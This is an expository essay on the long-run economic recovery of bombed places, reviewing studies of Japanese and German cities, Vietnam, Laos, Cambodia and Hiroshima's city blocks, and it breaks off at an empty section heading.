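A city's population can recover even if its industries do not. Davis and Weinstein (2008) studied manufacturing in 114 Japanese cities, divided into eight industries such as machinery, metals, textiles and processed food. The shock to manufacturing was much larger than the shock to population, with national manufacturing output falling by 87 percent between 1941 and 1946. It also varied between industries in the same city. In Nagoya, where many raids targeted particular factories, machinery output fell by more than 35 percent relative to the national industry between 1938 and 1948, while the city's share of national metals output rose by 64 percent.

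Davis and Weinstein's test compares what each industry in each city lost by 1948 with what it gained afterwards. If an industry has only one stable size, the two should match, so an industry that lost 60 log points regains 60. But there might, for example, be a second stable size, 40 log points below the first, which an industry moves towards if it loses 50 or more. An industry that lost 30 would then still regain 30, but one that lost 60 would regain only 20. On a graph of gains against losses, the hardest-hit industries would lie on a separate, lower line. Davis and Weinstein tested whether two, three or four such lines fitted the data better than one, after a penalty for the added complexity.

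One line fitted best for cities' total manufacturing and for the separate industries. In the ten cities with the most destruction per resident, for example, the median share of national manufacturing fell by nearly 25 percent between 1938 and 1948, and the median gain over the next two decades was 40 percent. For population, two lines fitted slightly better than one, but Davis and Weinstein rejected those estimates because they implied that damaged cities settled at a size about 10 percent larger than before, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

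Even without a threshold, some industries may not have fully recovered. By 1969 cities had regained about 74 percent of their lost share of total manufacturing, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from full recovery. Individual industries had regained only about 66 percent of their lost share, a statistically significant shortfall. When Hiroshima is excluded, they had regained 75 percent, and the shortfall is no longer significant.

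In the model with two stable sizes, the hardest-hit 15 percent of cases settled about a third below their old share. Davis and Weinstein rejected this model because the supposed new size was above the estimated threshold for recovery, so an industry of that size should have grown back to its old one. Slow recovery explains these numbers better than a permanent switch to a smaller size, although the data end too early to confirm it.

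All these figures measure relative recovery, and absolute recovery took longer. Davis and Weinstein chose 1969 as the end point because Japanese manufacturing as a whole did not return to its prewar trend until near the end of the 1960s. The typical bombed city had probably regained most of its population share by 1960, when Japanese industry was still below that trend.

### West and East German cities

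Germany provides a second test, with a similar amount of destruction. *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities during World War II* (Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, 2003) applied the method used for Japan to 103 cities, 81 in the West and 22 in the East. Air raids had destroyed about 40 percent of the homes in the larger cities, killed about 410,000 people and left seven million homeless. From 1942 British bombers aimed mainly at town centres. Their commanders often preferred places that were easy to find from the air and would burn well, including small historic towns of little economic importance. This helps the comparison because the worst-hit cities are less likely to have been those with the best prospects.

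Brakman and colleagues used the share of homes destroyed as their instrument. They could not rely on deaths, as was done for Japan, because the German death figures include many prisoners of war, foreign workers and refugees, whom the authorities often kept out of the shelters. They estimated a coefficient for West Germany of −0.42 by 1950 and −0.52 by 1963, and one for East Germany that was close to zero in both periods. Controlling for prewar growth hardly changed either result.

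The table applies each estimate to a city whose relative size fell by 26 percent (30 log points) during the war.

| Estimate | Coefficient | Relative size compared with before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1960 | −1.048 | 1 percent larger |
| Japan, 1960, controlling for prewar growth | −0.759 | 7 percent smaller |
| Japan, 1965, controlling for prewar growth | −1.027 | 1 percent larger |
| West Germany, 1950 | −0.42 | 16 percent smaller |
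| West Germany, 1963 | −0.52 | 13 percent smaller |
| East Germany, 1950 | 0.05 | 27 percent smaller |
| East Germany, 1964 | 0.003 | 26 percent smaller |

Brakman and colleagues conclude that bombing affected West German cities only temporarily, because in their model any coefficient between 0 and −1 implies that the loss eventually fades. This assumes that the same fraction of the remaining loss disappears in every period, and their two estimates do not fit that assumption well. West German cities made up 42 percent of the loss in the first four years. At that rate, only about a tenth of the loss would have remained by 1963, but about half did. Recovery started fast and then nearly stopped, as one would expect if some of the loss was permanent.

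Government money explains the West German recovery no better than the Japanese one. Cities that received more support under the federal housing law of 1950 grew more slowly, other things equal. The law distributed half of the money by postwar population, which favoured less damaged cities because most refugees from the lost eastern territories had settled there. It also favoured large cities, because officials measured damage by a city's share of the country's rubble instead of its rubble per resident.

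Public money may still have mattered for the country as a whole. It paid for more than half of housing reconstruction in the 1950s, and Brakman and colleagues cite evidence that rents covered the cost of rebuilding only because the government supported them. Without that support, fewer builders would have had a reason to replace the lost homes, leaving less housing for people who wanted to move back.

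### Why the German studies disagree

Three of the same economists, working with Maarten Bosker, later reached a different result. *Looking for Multiple Equilibria when Geography Matters* (Bosker, Brakman and colleagues 2005, final version 2007) applied the threshold test to German cities and found support for two stable sizes. The support was weaker when the test did not account for where the cities lay in relation to each other.

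The Japanese test assumed that a city's recovery depends only on its own losses. In the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, large cities lie a few kilometres apart and their firms buy from each other. A steelworks in Essen could survive the raids and still lose its customers when bombs destroyed the factories in Bochum and Duisburg. Two equally damaged cities might then recover differently because only one had badly damaged neighbours, and a test that ignores damage to neighbours could miss a threshold.

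*A Century of Shocks* (Bosker, Brakman and colleagues, 2006) followed 62 West German cities year by year from 1925 to 1999 and found that the hard-hit cities did not regain their relative size. Before the war the average city had moved fewer than two places in the ranking by population, but during the war it moved almost five. Würzburg, which lost almost 80 percent of its buildings, fell 17 places. The old pattern of city sizes did not return either. In 1939 eight of the 62 cities had less than a quarter of the average population. By 1945 only four did, and by 1999 only one. Some cities did return to their earlier rank. Flensburg, on the Danish border, rose 21 places during the war and lost them all afterwards.

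The studies disagree partly because the 2003 study tested whether badly bombed cities grew faster than others after the war, while *A Century of Shocks* tested whether they got back to where they had been. A city that regained half of its loss could have grown faster than others without getting back to where it had been. The two stable sizes could also produce partial recovery on average. If moderately damaged cities recovered fully and the worst-hit ones barely at all, a single regression line through both groups would show a partial recovery that few cities actually had.

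Refugees are another possible cause. Between 11 and 14 million Germans from the lost territories and eastern Europe arrived in what remained of Germany, and about 3.1 million of them lived in the 81 West German cities in 1960. They settled mainly in the less damaged cities, which raised those cities' population shares and lowered the shares of the bombed ones. Bombing affected where they settled, since they needed intact houses, but they came because Germany had lost the war. Any lasting shift therefore reflects defeat as well as bombing, much as Grebler concluded from his tour of the rebuilt cities.

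Some of the apparent losses may also have causes other than the war. These studies usually assume that each city would have continued on its prewar path. In *Mean Reversion of the German City System After WWII*, Nguyen (2019) points out that the Ruhr's coal industry began to decline around 1960. If a mining city shrank after that, the bombing might seem to have reduced its population permanently, even though the city would have shrunk anyway. Nguyen therefore compared each of 52 West German cities with a blend of American cities that had similar populations and industries before the war. By 1960, 38 of the 52 had reached or passed the population of their blend.

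Nguyen's method has its own weakness, because the American cities in the blends may have grown more slowly for reasons unrelated to the war. They received no comparable wave of refugees, and many were losing residents to the suburbs. Among the bombed cities that did not return to their blend, most of the larger ones ended up above it, and bombing is unlikely to have made them grow. Nguyen also reports that the published version of *A Century of Shocks* detected a lasting break in 17 cities, 15 of them downward, so even the study most often cited for permanent damage found it in only a minority of cities.

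Within a few years, West German cities clearly regained part of the population they had lost. It is still unclear whether they regained the rest, and whether the bombing or the other upheavals of those years slowed their recovery. Japan offers stronger evidence of full recovery, partly because its cities did not also have to adjust to the division of their country.

### East Germany and the role of institutions

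The contrast between West and East Germany looks like a natural experiment on institutions, because the cities had belonged to one country with one legal system and the same air forces had bombed them. In 1946, about 40 percent of the eastern cities in Brakman and colleagues' sample had at least as many people as in 1939, and this share hardly changed afterwards. In the West, the share rose from 30 percent in 1946 to 90 percent in 1960.

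Brakman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the planned economy. West Germany built 3.1 million homes between 1950 and 1961 and East Germany built 0.5 million, which they calculate as almost three times as many per head in the West. The East German government concentrated on new industrial towns such as Eisenhüttenstadt and left many old centres in ruins, though East Berlin was an exception. Many owners of damaged buildings had moved to the West, so nobody there had both the right and the incentive to rebuild. Firms and workers also could not freely choose where to go. A good location, such as a river site, can draw people back only if they are allowed to move there and can find housing.

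The East German cities that gained most in relative size between 1946 and 1964 tended to shrink in relative size between 1981 and 1999, a period that includes reunification. This fits the explanation that planners had kept cities at different sizes than they would have reached if people had chosen where to live.

But the difference between East and West already existed in 1950, a year after the two German states were founded. The building programmes of the 1950s therefore can't have caused it, though the Soviet occupation before 1949 may have. The new border also cut the East's main railways and roads off from much of the traffic between western Germany and eastern Europe, a loss that no domestic institution could have made up for. It changed the value of being located in cities that had depended on this trade, as had happened with Japan's ports in the seventeenth century. The regression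 includes only 21 eastern cities, too few to separate these causes statistically.

The eastern result also may not count as a failure to recover. When a government builds a steel town on empty land and sends workers there, the old cities' shares fall even if the plan succeeds. East Germany had functioning ministries, courts and factories, but they served aims other than restoring the prewar pattern of cities. *A Century of Shocks* leaves out East German cities partly because theories of city size assume that people and firms can move freely. The contrast between east and west supports the view that a bombed city regains its old place only if the rules let people rebuild it. It does not show what happens when institutions stop working, or how much poorer East Germans became.

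Mikhailova (2013), in *Looking for Multiple Equilibria in Russian Urban System*, studied how wartime evacuation and the Gulag, Stalin's system of labour camps, had changed the size of cities in another planned economy, the Soviet Union. After Stalin died in 1953, the state abolished the camps and lifted many restrictions on movement, but on average people did not begin to drift back to the old pattern. Mikhailova considers this consistent with multiple equilibria, but these shocks, unlike an air raid, were not temporary. The state had invested heavily in the places to which it sent people, so a town that prisoners had built still had its factories after the camps closed.

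## Living standards in bombed districts of Vietnam and Laos

The studies of Japanese and German cities mostly measure population, which can recover while residents stay poorer than they would otherwise have been. Research on Vietnam and Laos measures living standards directly. Both countries were also poor and largely rural when the bombing stopped, which makes them a harder test of recovery than Japan. If bombing can push a district into a poverty trap, it should have happened there. In 1976, a year after the war ended, Vietnam's income per head was $964 in 2005 dollars, almost the same as Burkina Faso's.

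### Measuring the bombing of Vietnam

The US Air Force dropped about 6.2 million tons of ordnance on Indochina between 1964 and 1973, nearly three times what it dropped in the Second World War. Miguel and Roland used American military records to count the bombs, missiles and rockets that fell on each of 584 Vietnamese districts. The average was 32 per square kilometre, but about 70 percent of the total fell on 10 percent of the districts, and many received none. The worst-hit province was Quang Tri, near the 17th parallel, which separated North from South Vietnam. Only 11 of its 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

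A simple comparison of bombed and unbombed districts would make bombing appear to raise living standards even if it had no effect, because some of the poorest districts are in the northwest, which American planners largely spared to avoid provoking China. Miguel and Roland therefore used distance from the 17th parallel as an instrumental variable. The heaviest fighting took place around the border there, and local conditions had little influence on where the border was drawn. It was negotiated at Geneva in 1954, where the Americans wanted a line farther north and the Soviets wanted one farther south.

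Districts were hit by an estimated 17 fewer bombs, missiles and rockets per square kilometre for each degree of latitude (about 110 kilometres) they lay from the border. The estimates control for each district's soil, altitude and climate, whether it lay in the former South Vietnam, and its province's population density in 1960–61.

### Bombed districts 25 years later

The table shows the 2011 study's estimates of how much a place with average bombing differed from one with none. The figures for poverty, electricity and literacy were estimated with the instrument. The other two come from direct comparisons of 55 provinces.

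| Outcome | National average | Effect of average bombing | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate, 1999 | 41 percent | +0.8 points | −1.9 to +3.5 |
| Households with electricity, 1999 | 71 percent | +6 points | +0.3 to +12 |
| Literacy rate, 1999 | 88 percent | +1 point | −1 to +4 |
| People per square kilometre, 1999 | 465 | +4 | −26 to +34 |
| Growth in consumption per head, 1992/93 to 2002 | 74 percent | +10 points | +5 to +14 |

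None of these outcomes shows lasting harm. In 1992/93 people in a province with average bombing consumed 2 to 3 percent less than people in an unbombed one, and by 2002 they consumed slightly more. Neither gap is statistically significant. Between those years, consumption grew about one percentage point a year faster in the bombed province, and that difference is significant. The Solow model predicts such faster growth in a place that is rebuilding its capital stock. Nobody knows how far living standards fell at first, because Vietnam collected almost no local economic data in the 1970s and 1980s.

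Bombed districts had better access to electricity than others, so new construction there must have more than replaced what the war destroyed. Other effects of the war persisted. More people in heavily bombed provinces belonged to veterans' associations, and disability may have been more common. Adults born in the 1960s in provinces with average bombing were about half a centimetre shorter than those born in unbombed provinces, though older people in the same bombed provinces were also somewhat shorter.

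The poverty estimate is precise only for districts with average bombing. For a district hit by 200 bombs, missiles and rockets per square kilometre, the same coefficients imply a poverty rate 5 percentage points higher than without bombing, with a range from 12 points lower to 22 points higher. The study therefore rules out large lasting harm in a typical district, but not in the most heavily bombed ones.

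Quang Tri may be such an exception. Miguel and Roland also estimated, without the instrument, how the effect of bombing varied with its intensity. Poverty was lower in more heavily bombed districts up to about 300 bombs per square kilometre, then rose with heavier bombing. They attribute this rise partly to high poverty in Quang Tri and suggest that harm may persist after bombing that intense, though they call this speculative. Even in the most heavily bombed districts, estimated poverty was no higher than in similar unbombed ones.

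### The 2023 correction

Joan Barceló, Toan Luu Duc Huynh and Edmund Malesky spotted a mapping error in the 2011 study. Miguel and Roland corrected it in 2023, in *Corrigendum to “The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam”*. While converting coordinates, they had placed districts about 2° of latitude, or some 220 kilometres, too far north, so the study's measure of distance from the 17th parallel was actually distance from a line well to the south of it. The variable that marks former South Vietnam was also wrong for two provinces, Hue and Quang Tri, and 17 districts.

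The error matters little for most of the country. It made a district near Hanoi look farther from the border than it was, but it did the same to neighbouring districts, so their order by distance stayed the same. The corrected instrument is close to the old one. After controlling for the difference between North and South, each extra degree on the old measure corresponds to 0.90 of a degree on the new one. Miguel and Roland report that the coefficients and standard errors "change only modestly" and that their findings remain largely the same. The published estimate of 0.8 points for poverty predates the correction, so it is best read as close to zero rather than as an exact figure.

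The error mattered most just south of the border, where a district that was actually farther from the 17th parallel could appear closer to it. That strip includes most of Quang Tri, so the original figures are probably least reliable where the bombing was heaviest.

### Weaknesses of the border as an instrument

Distance from the 17th parallel could also affect living standards in ways unrelated to the war. Districts near the old border are far from Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, the two places that grew fastest after the war. This remoteness should make those districts poorer, which would exaggerate the harm from bombing, so it strengthens Miguel and Roland's finding of no harm.

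Politics could bias the result the other way. If the Communist Party was already stronger near the border before the war, the government might have favoured those districts after 1975 even if no bombs had fallen there, which would hide some of the damage. In a dispute over Barceló's study of whether bombing made Vietnamese people more active in civic life, Malesky and Nguyen argue that the party's prewar strength explains the pattern better. Barceló replies in *Omitted Variable Bias and Wartime Legacies* (2024) that they left out geographic controls that the method needs and that Miguel and Roland had included.

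The link between distance and bombing is also fairly weak. Yamada and Yamada (2021), in *The long-term causal effect of U.S. bombing missions on economic development*, point out that the 2011 study reports no test of its strength, but the published figures allow a rough one. The estimated effect of distance is 2.8 times its standard error. Squaring that ratio gives about 8, below the rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. A weak instrument biases the result towards that of a direct comparison, which here showed slightly less poverty in bombed districts. Without Quang Tri province, the same calculation gives about 21, so distance seems to be a strong enough instrument for the rest of the country.

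Miguel and Roland controlled for population density in 1960–61, so Yamada and Yamada go too far when they also object that the study did not control for economic conditions before the bombing. But Miguel and Roland had density figures only for whole provinces, so a district that had been unusually poor or rich for its province could still distort the result.

### State investment and the cost to the country

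The Vietnamese government put extra money into the more heavily bombed provinces in the early 1980s. In the late 1970s, while the country was fighting in Cambodia and on its border with China, the more heavily bombed half of the provinces received about as much state investment per head as the other half. Between 1981 and 1985 they received an average of 31 percent more, and in 1985 alone they received 50 percent more. Miguel and Roland can't tell whether the government was rewarding these provinces for their part in the war or investing where it expected the highest returns. The link between bombing and investment in 1985 is not quite statistically significant, even by the loosest usual standard.

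If this money mattered, Vietnam recovered differently from Japan and West Germany, where government aid to particular cities explained little of the recovery. The study measures the effect of bombing followed by state help, so a country whose government cannot move resources to damaged areas might fare worse after the same bombing.

Other features of the war made recovery easier. Much of the bombing hit forest and farmland, where most of what was destroyed would grow back. In the North, up to half a million people worked on repairs while the raids continued, and replaced broken bridges with dirt fords and pontoons. Teachers split their classes into small groups, often with foxholes and helmets for the pupils. Most displaced families seem to have gone home soon after the war, though there are no reliable migration figures for those years.

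The transfers also show why this design cannot measure Vietnam's total loss from the war. Suppose two provinces would each have produced 100 units without a war, and bombing reduces one province's output to 90. If the government moves 5 units from the undamaged province to the damaged one, both end up with 95. Comparing them would show no effect of bombing, although the country has lost 10 units.

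Vietnam's economic output per head grew by about 6 percent a year between 1993 and 2003, so the country as a whole was clearly not in a poverty trap. It may still have been much poorer than it would have been without the war. In 2005 its income per head was $3,256, compared with $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. Miguel and Roland mention this gap as a hint of the war's economic harm, but Vietnam also had a centrally planned economy until the late 1980s, and nobody can say how much of the gap each caused.

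They also warn that countries which recover well are more likely to collect the data such a study needs. Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo have no comparable records, so this kind of research may overstate how well countries recover.

### Laos after the secret war

Laos had a similar war with a worse outcome. Between 1964 and 1973, the United States flew 580,000 bombing missions there without telling the American public. Many targeted the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads, footpaths and tunnels that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. Others hit the Plain of Jars in the north. More than two million tons of bombs fell on Laos, more per person than on any other country in history.

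Riaño and Valencia Caicedo (2024) found in *Collateral Damage* that heavily bombed areas were still less developed almost fifty years later. GDP per head was about 7.1 percent lower where bombing was heavier by one standard deviation, a measure of how much areas typically differ.

Since Laos has no GDP figures for small areas, the estimate relies on satellite images of lights at night. In a 2022 draft of *Collateral Damage*, Riaño and Valencia Caicedo divided Laos into 2,216 squares, 10 kilometres on each side, and compared squares in the same district. Squares with one standard deviation more bombing gave off less light, and the difference equalled 36 percent of the average. Earlier research on whole countries found that 1 percent more light goes with about 0.28 percent more GDP, so the draft put the loss of GDP at about 10 percent. The published estimate is lower. Both percentages are rough,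 because light and income may not be related in the same way in a small rural square as in a whole country.

Because bombing targets weren't chosen at random, Riaño and Valencia Caicedo used two instruments, the distance to the parts of the Ho Chi Minh Trail that pilots could not see from the air and the distance to the nearest American air base outside Laos built before the war. In the draft, the instruments gave an effect on light at night almost four times as large as the direct comparison. They think this is because bombers had aimed at more productive places, whose natural advantages hid some of the damage. The estimate may also be larger because land near a hidden jungle trail would have developed slowly even without the bombing. They control for terrain, climate and distance to the Vietnamese border, which reduces this concern but can't remove it.

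The bombed squares in Laos also did not catch up. Between 1993 and 2013 their night-time lights brightened no faster than those of other squares, and by most estimates more slowly. But in Vietnam, the bombed provinces grew faster than other provinces during the 1990s.

### Why the damage lasted

Cluster bombs scattered more than 270 million bomblets over Laos, and about a third did not explode. The unexploded ones have since killed or injured around 50,000 people, including many children. A farmer who ploughs deeper or clears a new field may set one off, and anyone building a road or a school has to search the ground first. As of the 2022 draft, clearance teams had cleared less than 1 percent of the contamination. Spending on clearance was about $4.9 million a year, while the bombing had cost $13.3 million a day.

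Accident records since 1950 link these injuries to the air war. In the 1950s, before the raids, accidents were no more common in areas that were later bombed than elsewhere. They became more common there from the 1960s onwards, and the link had weakened but was still visible in the 2000s. Census data also show that heavily bombed villages have more contaminated farmland. Farms in contaminated areas are smaller, even though these areas tend to be well suited to crops.

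Riaño and Valencia Caicedo then tested whether unexploded bombs account for the whole loss. If they do, the link between bombing and dim lights should vanish once the comparison controls for the number of accidents in each square. The link weakened but did not vanish. However, accidents are a poor measure of the danger, because people avoid the fields they fear most, and an unused field has no accidents but also produces no crops. The test therefore probably understates the role of unexploded bombs, though other causes may also contribute.

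Riaño and Valencia Caicedo studied how bombing affected schooling in Laos by comparing people of different ages from more and less heavily bombed provinces. Bombing made no difference to the education of people who were 17 or older in 1964, because they had finished school before the raids. Among people who were children during the war or its aftermath, those from heavily bombed provinces got up to 0.2 years less schooling, a loss of 5 percent from an average of four years. The gap closed for children born later. But in 2005, the people who had missed school were in the middle of their working lives. They were less likely to have a job, and those who had one were more likely to work on farms and less likely to work in services.

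People from the affected generations also moved less. About 11 percent of Laotians in the census had left the province where they were born, and exposure to bombing lowered the chance of moving by about one percentage point. When fewer people leave, incomes in bombed and unbombed areas even out more slowly. The losses in schooling and employment were concentrated among those who had stayed. The draft does not establish why they stayed. They may have lacked the education for city jobs, or damaged roads may have made moving expensive.

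A shortage of public services may have added to the harm. Heavily bombed villages were less likely to have electricity or a water supply, and contaminated villages were less likely to have a primary school. Unexploded bombs make this infrastructure harder to build.

### A second study of Laos

Yamada and Yamada also used satellite images, but they compared about 10,000 villages and studied the north and south of the country separately. In the north, heavily bombed villages were darker than others in 1992, 2005 and 2013, and the estimated gap was four times as large in 2013 as in 1992. Average light in the north also grew almost fourfold over those years, so the gap may have widened only because electricity was spreading elsewhere while the bombed villages stayed dark. Even so, the bombed villages did not catch up, which is consistent with Riaño and Valencia Caicedo's findings.

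The two studies disagree about southern Laos. Yamada and Yamada found no lasting harm there, and weak statistical evidence that bombed villages were somewhat brighter at night in 2013. Riaño and Valencia Caicedo found harm in both halves of the country, with slightly more in the south.

The Ho Chi Minh Trail may explain the difference. Yamada and Yamada used distance to the trail as their instrument for the south. During the war, the trail had grown from a jungle footpath into a large road network. They suggest that these roads later helped the local economy, as did a highway project that Vietnam announced in 2000. If so, places near the trail got both more bombs and better roads, and their estimate mixes the harm from the bombs with the benefit of the roads. Riaño and Valencia Caicedo avoided much of this problem by using only the hidden parts of the trail and controlling for roads, so their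 result for the south is more convincing.

Some of the apparent harm in the north may be due to remoteness, even though Yamada and Yamada control for altitude, slope and 1950 population. Their instrument there is a village's distance to the most heavily bombed village in Xieng Khouang, a mountainous province. The quarter of northern villages closest to it average 935 metres above sea level, compared with 671 metres for the north as a whole, and satellites detected no light from any of them in 1992. When Yamada and Yamada left out the 48 villages nearest the centre of the bombing, the effect remained clear in 2013 but was no longer statistically significant in 1992.

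They found no loss of population in the north, even though its bombed villages were darker at night. Anyone measuring only population, as most studies of Japan and Germany do, would have concluded that northern Laos had recovered. But the population data are for squares roughly 10 kilometres wide, which cover three or four villages on average, so they may miss differences between neighbouring villages. Using the 2005 census, which counts each village, Riaño and Valencia Caicedo did find fewer people per square kilometre where more bombs had fallen.

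### Why Vietnam and Laos differ

Differences in measurement do not appear to explain the contrast between Vietnam and Laos. Riaño and Valencia Caicedo used squares much smaller than Vietnamese districts, but they still found harm when they repeated the analysis for whole Laotian districts. Bombed villages also did worse when they replaced lights with household spending and poverty in 2005, which are close to the measures used for Vietnam. Timing can't explain the contrast either, because the Laotian data run from 20 to 40 years after the bombing and the Vietnamese data fall within that range.

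The Vietnamese study is precise enough to detect a loss as large as the one in Laos. Across provinces, one standard deviation more bombing was associated with about 4 percent higher consumption in 2002, with a range from 2 percent lower to 10 percent higher. The 7 percent loss in Laos is well outside that range. This comparison between the countries is rough, because a standard deviation is a different amount of bombing in each and the Vietnamese provincial figures do not use the instrument, but it suggests that the two countries really did differ.

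Differences in government policy are a stronger rival explanation. Vietnam invested more in its bombed provinces and cleared mines from the countryside, and access to electricity became better where more bombs had fallen. In Laos, bombed villages had worse access to electricity, and the government set up a national authority for unexploded bombs only in 2006. Ideology probably doesn't explain the difference, because communist parties won both wars in 1975 and both governments began market reforms in the 1980s. In Laos, as in Vietnam, many of the bombs had fallen on territory that the winning side held, so the new Lao government had similar political reasons to help, but it may have had less money and fewer officials.

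The effect of a weak state is hard to separate from the effect of unexploded bombs. A weak state leaves bombs in the ground, which makes everything it builds more expensive. Comparing only two countries cannot show which mattered more.

Cambodia allows a better test, because places there shared a government but differed in how many bombs failed to explode. Bombs usually go off when they hit hard ground, but they are more likely to sink into soft ground without exploding. Lenhart, Norris and Ta (2025), in *The aerial bombing of Cambodia and the recovery of communities*, first confirmed that bombed areas with soft soil have more accidents today. They then drew boundaries around the bombed areas and compared households just inside and just outside them, separately for hard and soft ground.

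On hard ground, the bombed side was better off when the surveys were done, more than thirty years later. Women there were taller for their age, and anaemia was 3 percentage points less common. Incomes were higher, there were more markets, and clinics were closer. On soft ground, the bombed side had dimmer lights and lower crop yields, and families were more likely to run short of food. Women's health there was about the same as on the unbombed side or slightly worse.

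This is the best evidence that unexploded bombs themselves cause lasting harm, since the same air force bombed both kinds of ground and the same government ruled them afterwards. It isn't conclusive, because soft ground is also more fertile, so people there depend more on farming, and bombing may have harmed farms in other ways. The gains on hard ground are also surprisingly large, which could mean that bombers chose places with better prospects. Lenhart and colleagues checked for this and found no difference at the time of the bombing between the two sides of the boundaries in population density, farming or distance to main roads and railways.

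The Cambodian result also suggests that district averages in Vietnam could miss some lasting damage. An average can show no harm when some villages have recovered fully or even gained while others still have bombs in their fields. Miguel and Roland could not check for this because they lacked complete data on unexploded bombs. Riaño and Valencia Caicedo cite work by Nguyen, Tran and Vu that found less investment in the more contaminated parts of Vietnam, as one would expect if some damage had lasted.

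In Laos, the bombing continued to do harm after the raids ended in 1973 because unexploded bombs remained in the soil. While digging was dangerous, people could not invest their savings in rebuilding a district as they normally would. If this explanation is right, clearing the bombs should allow growth to resume, even decades later. Mozambique provides some evidence for this. Research by Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, cited by both Riaño and Valencia Caicedo and Lenhart and colleagues, found that clearing the landmines left by the country's civil war raised economic activity, with especially large returns near transport hubs. At the pace of clearance that Riaño and Valencia Caicedo describe, Laos would need more than a century to clear its unexploded bombs.

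## Neighbourhoods inside destroyed cities

A city's total population, like a district average in Vietnam, can hide lasting local damage. To find out whether people rebuilt Hiroshima's flattened centre or settled around it, researchers need figures for small areas within the city. They often have to digitise these figures from old paper records.

### Hiroshima block by block

*The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) follows 174 city blocks in Hiroshima from the 1930s to 1975. The average block covered about a third of a square kilometre.

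Before the war, Hiroshima's population density was highest in the centre and fell with distance from it. American planners had spared the city from ordinary air raids because they wanted to measure the effects of the atomic bomb, so nearly all the damage came from that one explosion. The bomb exploded near the centre, destroying almost every building within 2 kilometres and killing almost everyone within 1 kilometre. The outskirts suffered much less and took in survivors, so the centre went from the most densely populated part of the city to the least. By November 1945 the area more than 3 kilometres from the explosion had 42 percent more people than before the bombing, although the city as a whole had lost about three-fifths of its population.

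By 1950 density was again highest in the centre. Jobs returned there too. In 1959, as in 1931, the most expensive land in the city was next to Hacchobori, part of the prewar business district.

Takeda and Yamagishi measured recovery much as Davis and Weinstein did for whole cities, with a coefficient of −1 for full recovery and 0 for none. Their estimate for 1945 to 1950 is −0.71, or −0.83 when they control for prewar growth and the characteristics of each site. Recovery was therefore strong for five years, but incomplete. If a central block lost 95 percent of its density relative to a block whose density did not change, by 1950 it would have been back to 42 percent of its former relative density on the first estimate and 60 percent on the second.

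The shortfall was larger in absolute terms. The average block had about 24,000 people per square kilometre in 1936, 12,000 in 1950 and 17,000 in 1960. Some of that decline would have happened without the bomb, because the centre was already losing population share to the suburbs in the 1930s. The centre recovered within five years only in relative terms, by again becoming the densest part of the city.

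The population figures for individual blocks are partly estimates. Officials counted people in 1945 and 1950 only for areas larger than a block, so Takeda and Yamagishi estimated each block's 1945 population from its prewar population and the share of its buildings that the bomb destroyed. If they set a block's 1945 population too low, they would exaggerate both its loss and its recovery. But density in 1950 was much closer to density in 1936 than to density in 1945, and errors in the 1945 figures alone could not produce the similarity between 1936 and 1950. The sample also leaves out blocks that later became parks, including the Peace Memorial Park, so it omits some central areas where residents could not return.

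### Why good sites do not explain the recovery

Davis and Weinstein argued that lasting advantages of location drew people back to Japan's bombed cities. If the same were true of blocks within Hiroshima, the estimated recovery should shrink or disappear when comparing blocks with similar sites. Takeda and Yamagishi controlled for each block's altitude, slope, soil, share of buildings that had survived, and distance to water, the nearest station, the port and historic sites. The estimated recovery became stronger, with the coefficient moving from −0.71 to −0.84. Among blocks within 3 kilometres of the centre, where sites differ even less, the coefficient was −0.90.

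The history supports the same conclusion. Hiroshima lies on a flat river delta, so the centre had few natural advantages over a block 2 kilometres away. The bomb had destroyed its other attractions, which were the castle, the shops and the jobs. In 1945, a newcomer who considered only the condition of the streets would have chosen the outskirts.

Nagasaki's recovery is evidence against the explanation that builders simply wanted cleared land. The bomb there missed the centre and flattened an outlying district, so the centre might have moved to that district if empty plots had been the main attraction. Instead, people returned to roughly the prewar pattern, with a coefficient of −0.88 that is statistically indistinguishable from full recovery.

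Statistical controls cannot account for advantages that nobody measured, such as a pleasant view. To weigh these against the benefits of density, Takeda and Yamagishi built a model of how people choose where to live and work.

### How the model works

Each person in the model picks one block to live in and one to work in. The value of that pair in a single period is

ln u = ln B + ln w − ln κ

Here B is how pleasant the home block is, w is the wage in the work block, and κ is how burdensome the commute between them is. A well-paid job in the centre attracts people who live nearby more than people who would have to cross the city to reach it.

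Density raises both wages and pleasantness:

w = a × (workers per square kilometre)^α

B = b × (residents per square kilometre)^β

The terms a and b stand for the block's own advantages, including the hidden ones. The exponents α and β measure increasing returns, which can arise because a street with more shops attracts more customers, or because people like to live near restaurants and friends.

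Moving is difficult, so only some people can change their home and workplace in each five-year period. In the 1960 census, 86 percent of people had stayed in the same home over the previous year, which implies that about 53 percent get a chance to move within five years. Takeda and Yamagishi assumed a higher share, 90 percent, for 1945 to 1950 because the war had uprooted so many people.

Expectations matter because someone who settles in a block may be unable to leave it for years. The value of settling there is

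V(now) = ln u + (1 − θ) × ρ × V(next period) + θ × W

where θ is the chance of being able to move and W is the present value of choosing again. The discount factor ρ is 0.66, so people weigh the next five-year period about two-thirds as heavily as the current one. A shopkeeper thinking about a plot in the ruined centre therefore has to guess how many customers will live nearby in 1950 and 1955. The customers are making the same guess about the shops. In the model, everyone guesses right.

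Takeda and Yamagishi estimated the strength of increasing returns using data from 1955 to 1975, after the rapid recovery. They assumed that, apart from the effects of density, blocks near the centre did not systematically gain or lose appeal over those years relative to blocks farther out. The estimates are 0.19 for α and 0.18 for β, so doubling a block's density makes it about 14 percent more productive and 13 percent more pleasant. (The draft gives 19 and 18 percent, but 2^0.19 is 1.14 and 2^0.18 is 1.13.) In a well-known survey of other places, the exponent for productivity is between 0.03 and 0.08, though several recent studies find values closer to Hiroshima's.

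The model's predictions account for about 88 percent of the variation in population density between blocks in 1950, a year that Takeda and Yamagishi did not use to estimate it. Distance from the centre alone accounts for about 20 percent. This test is easier than it sounds because people in the model foresee the dense centre that appears in the later data. The result shows that the recovery made sense for people who expected it, but doesn't show that anyone could have forecast it in 1945.

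When Takeda and Yamagishi remove the benefits of density from their model (by setting α and β to zero), the centre no longer recovers. By the model's estimates, the sites' own advantages were not enough to bring people back.

### A Hiroshima without its old centre

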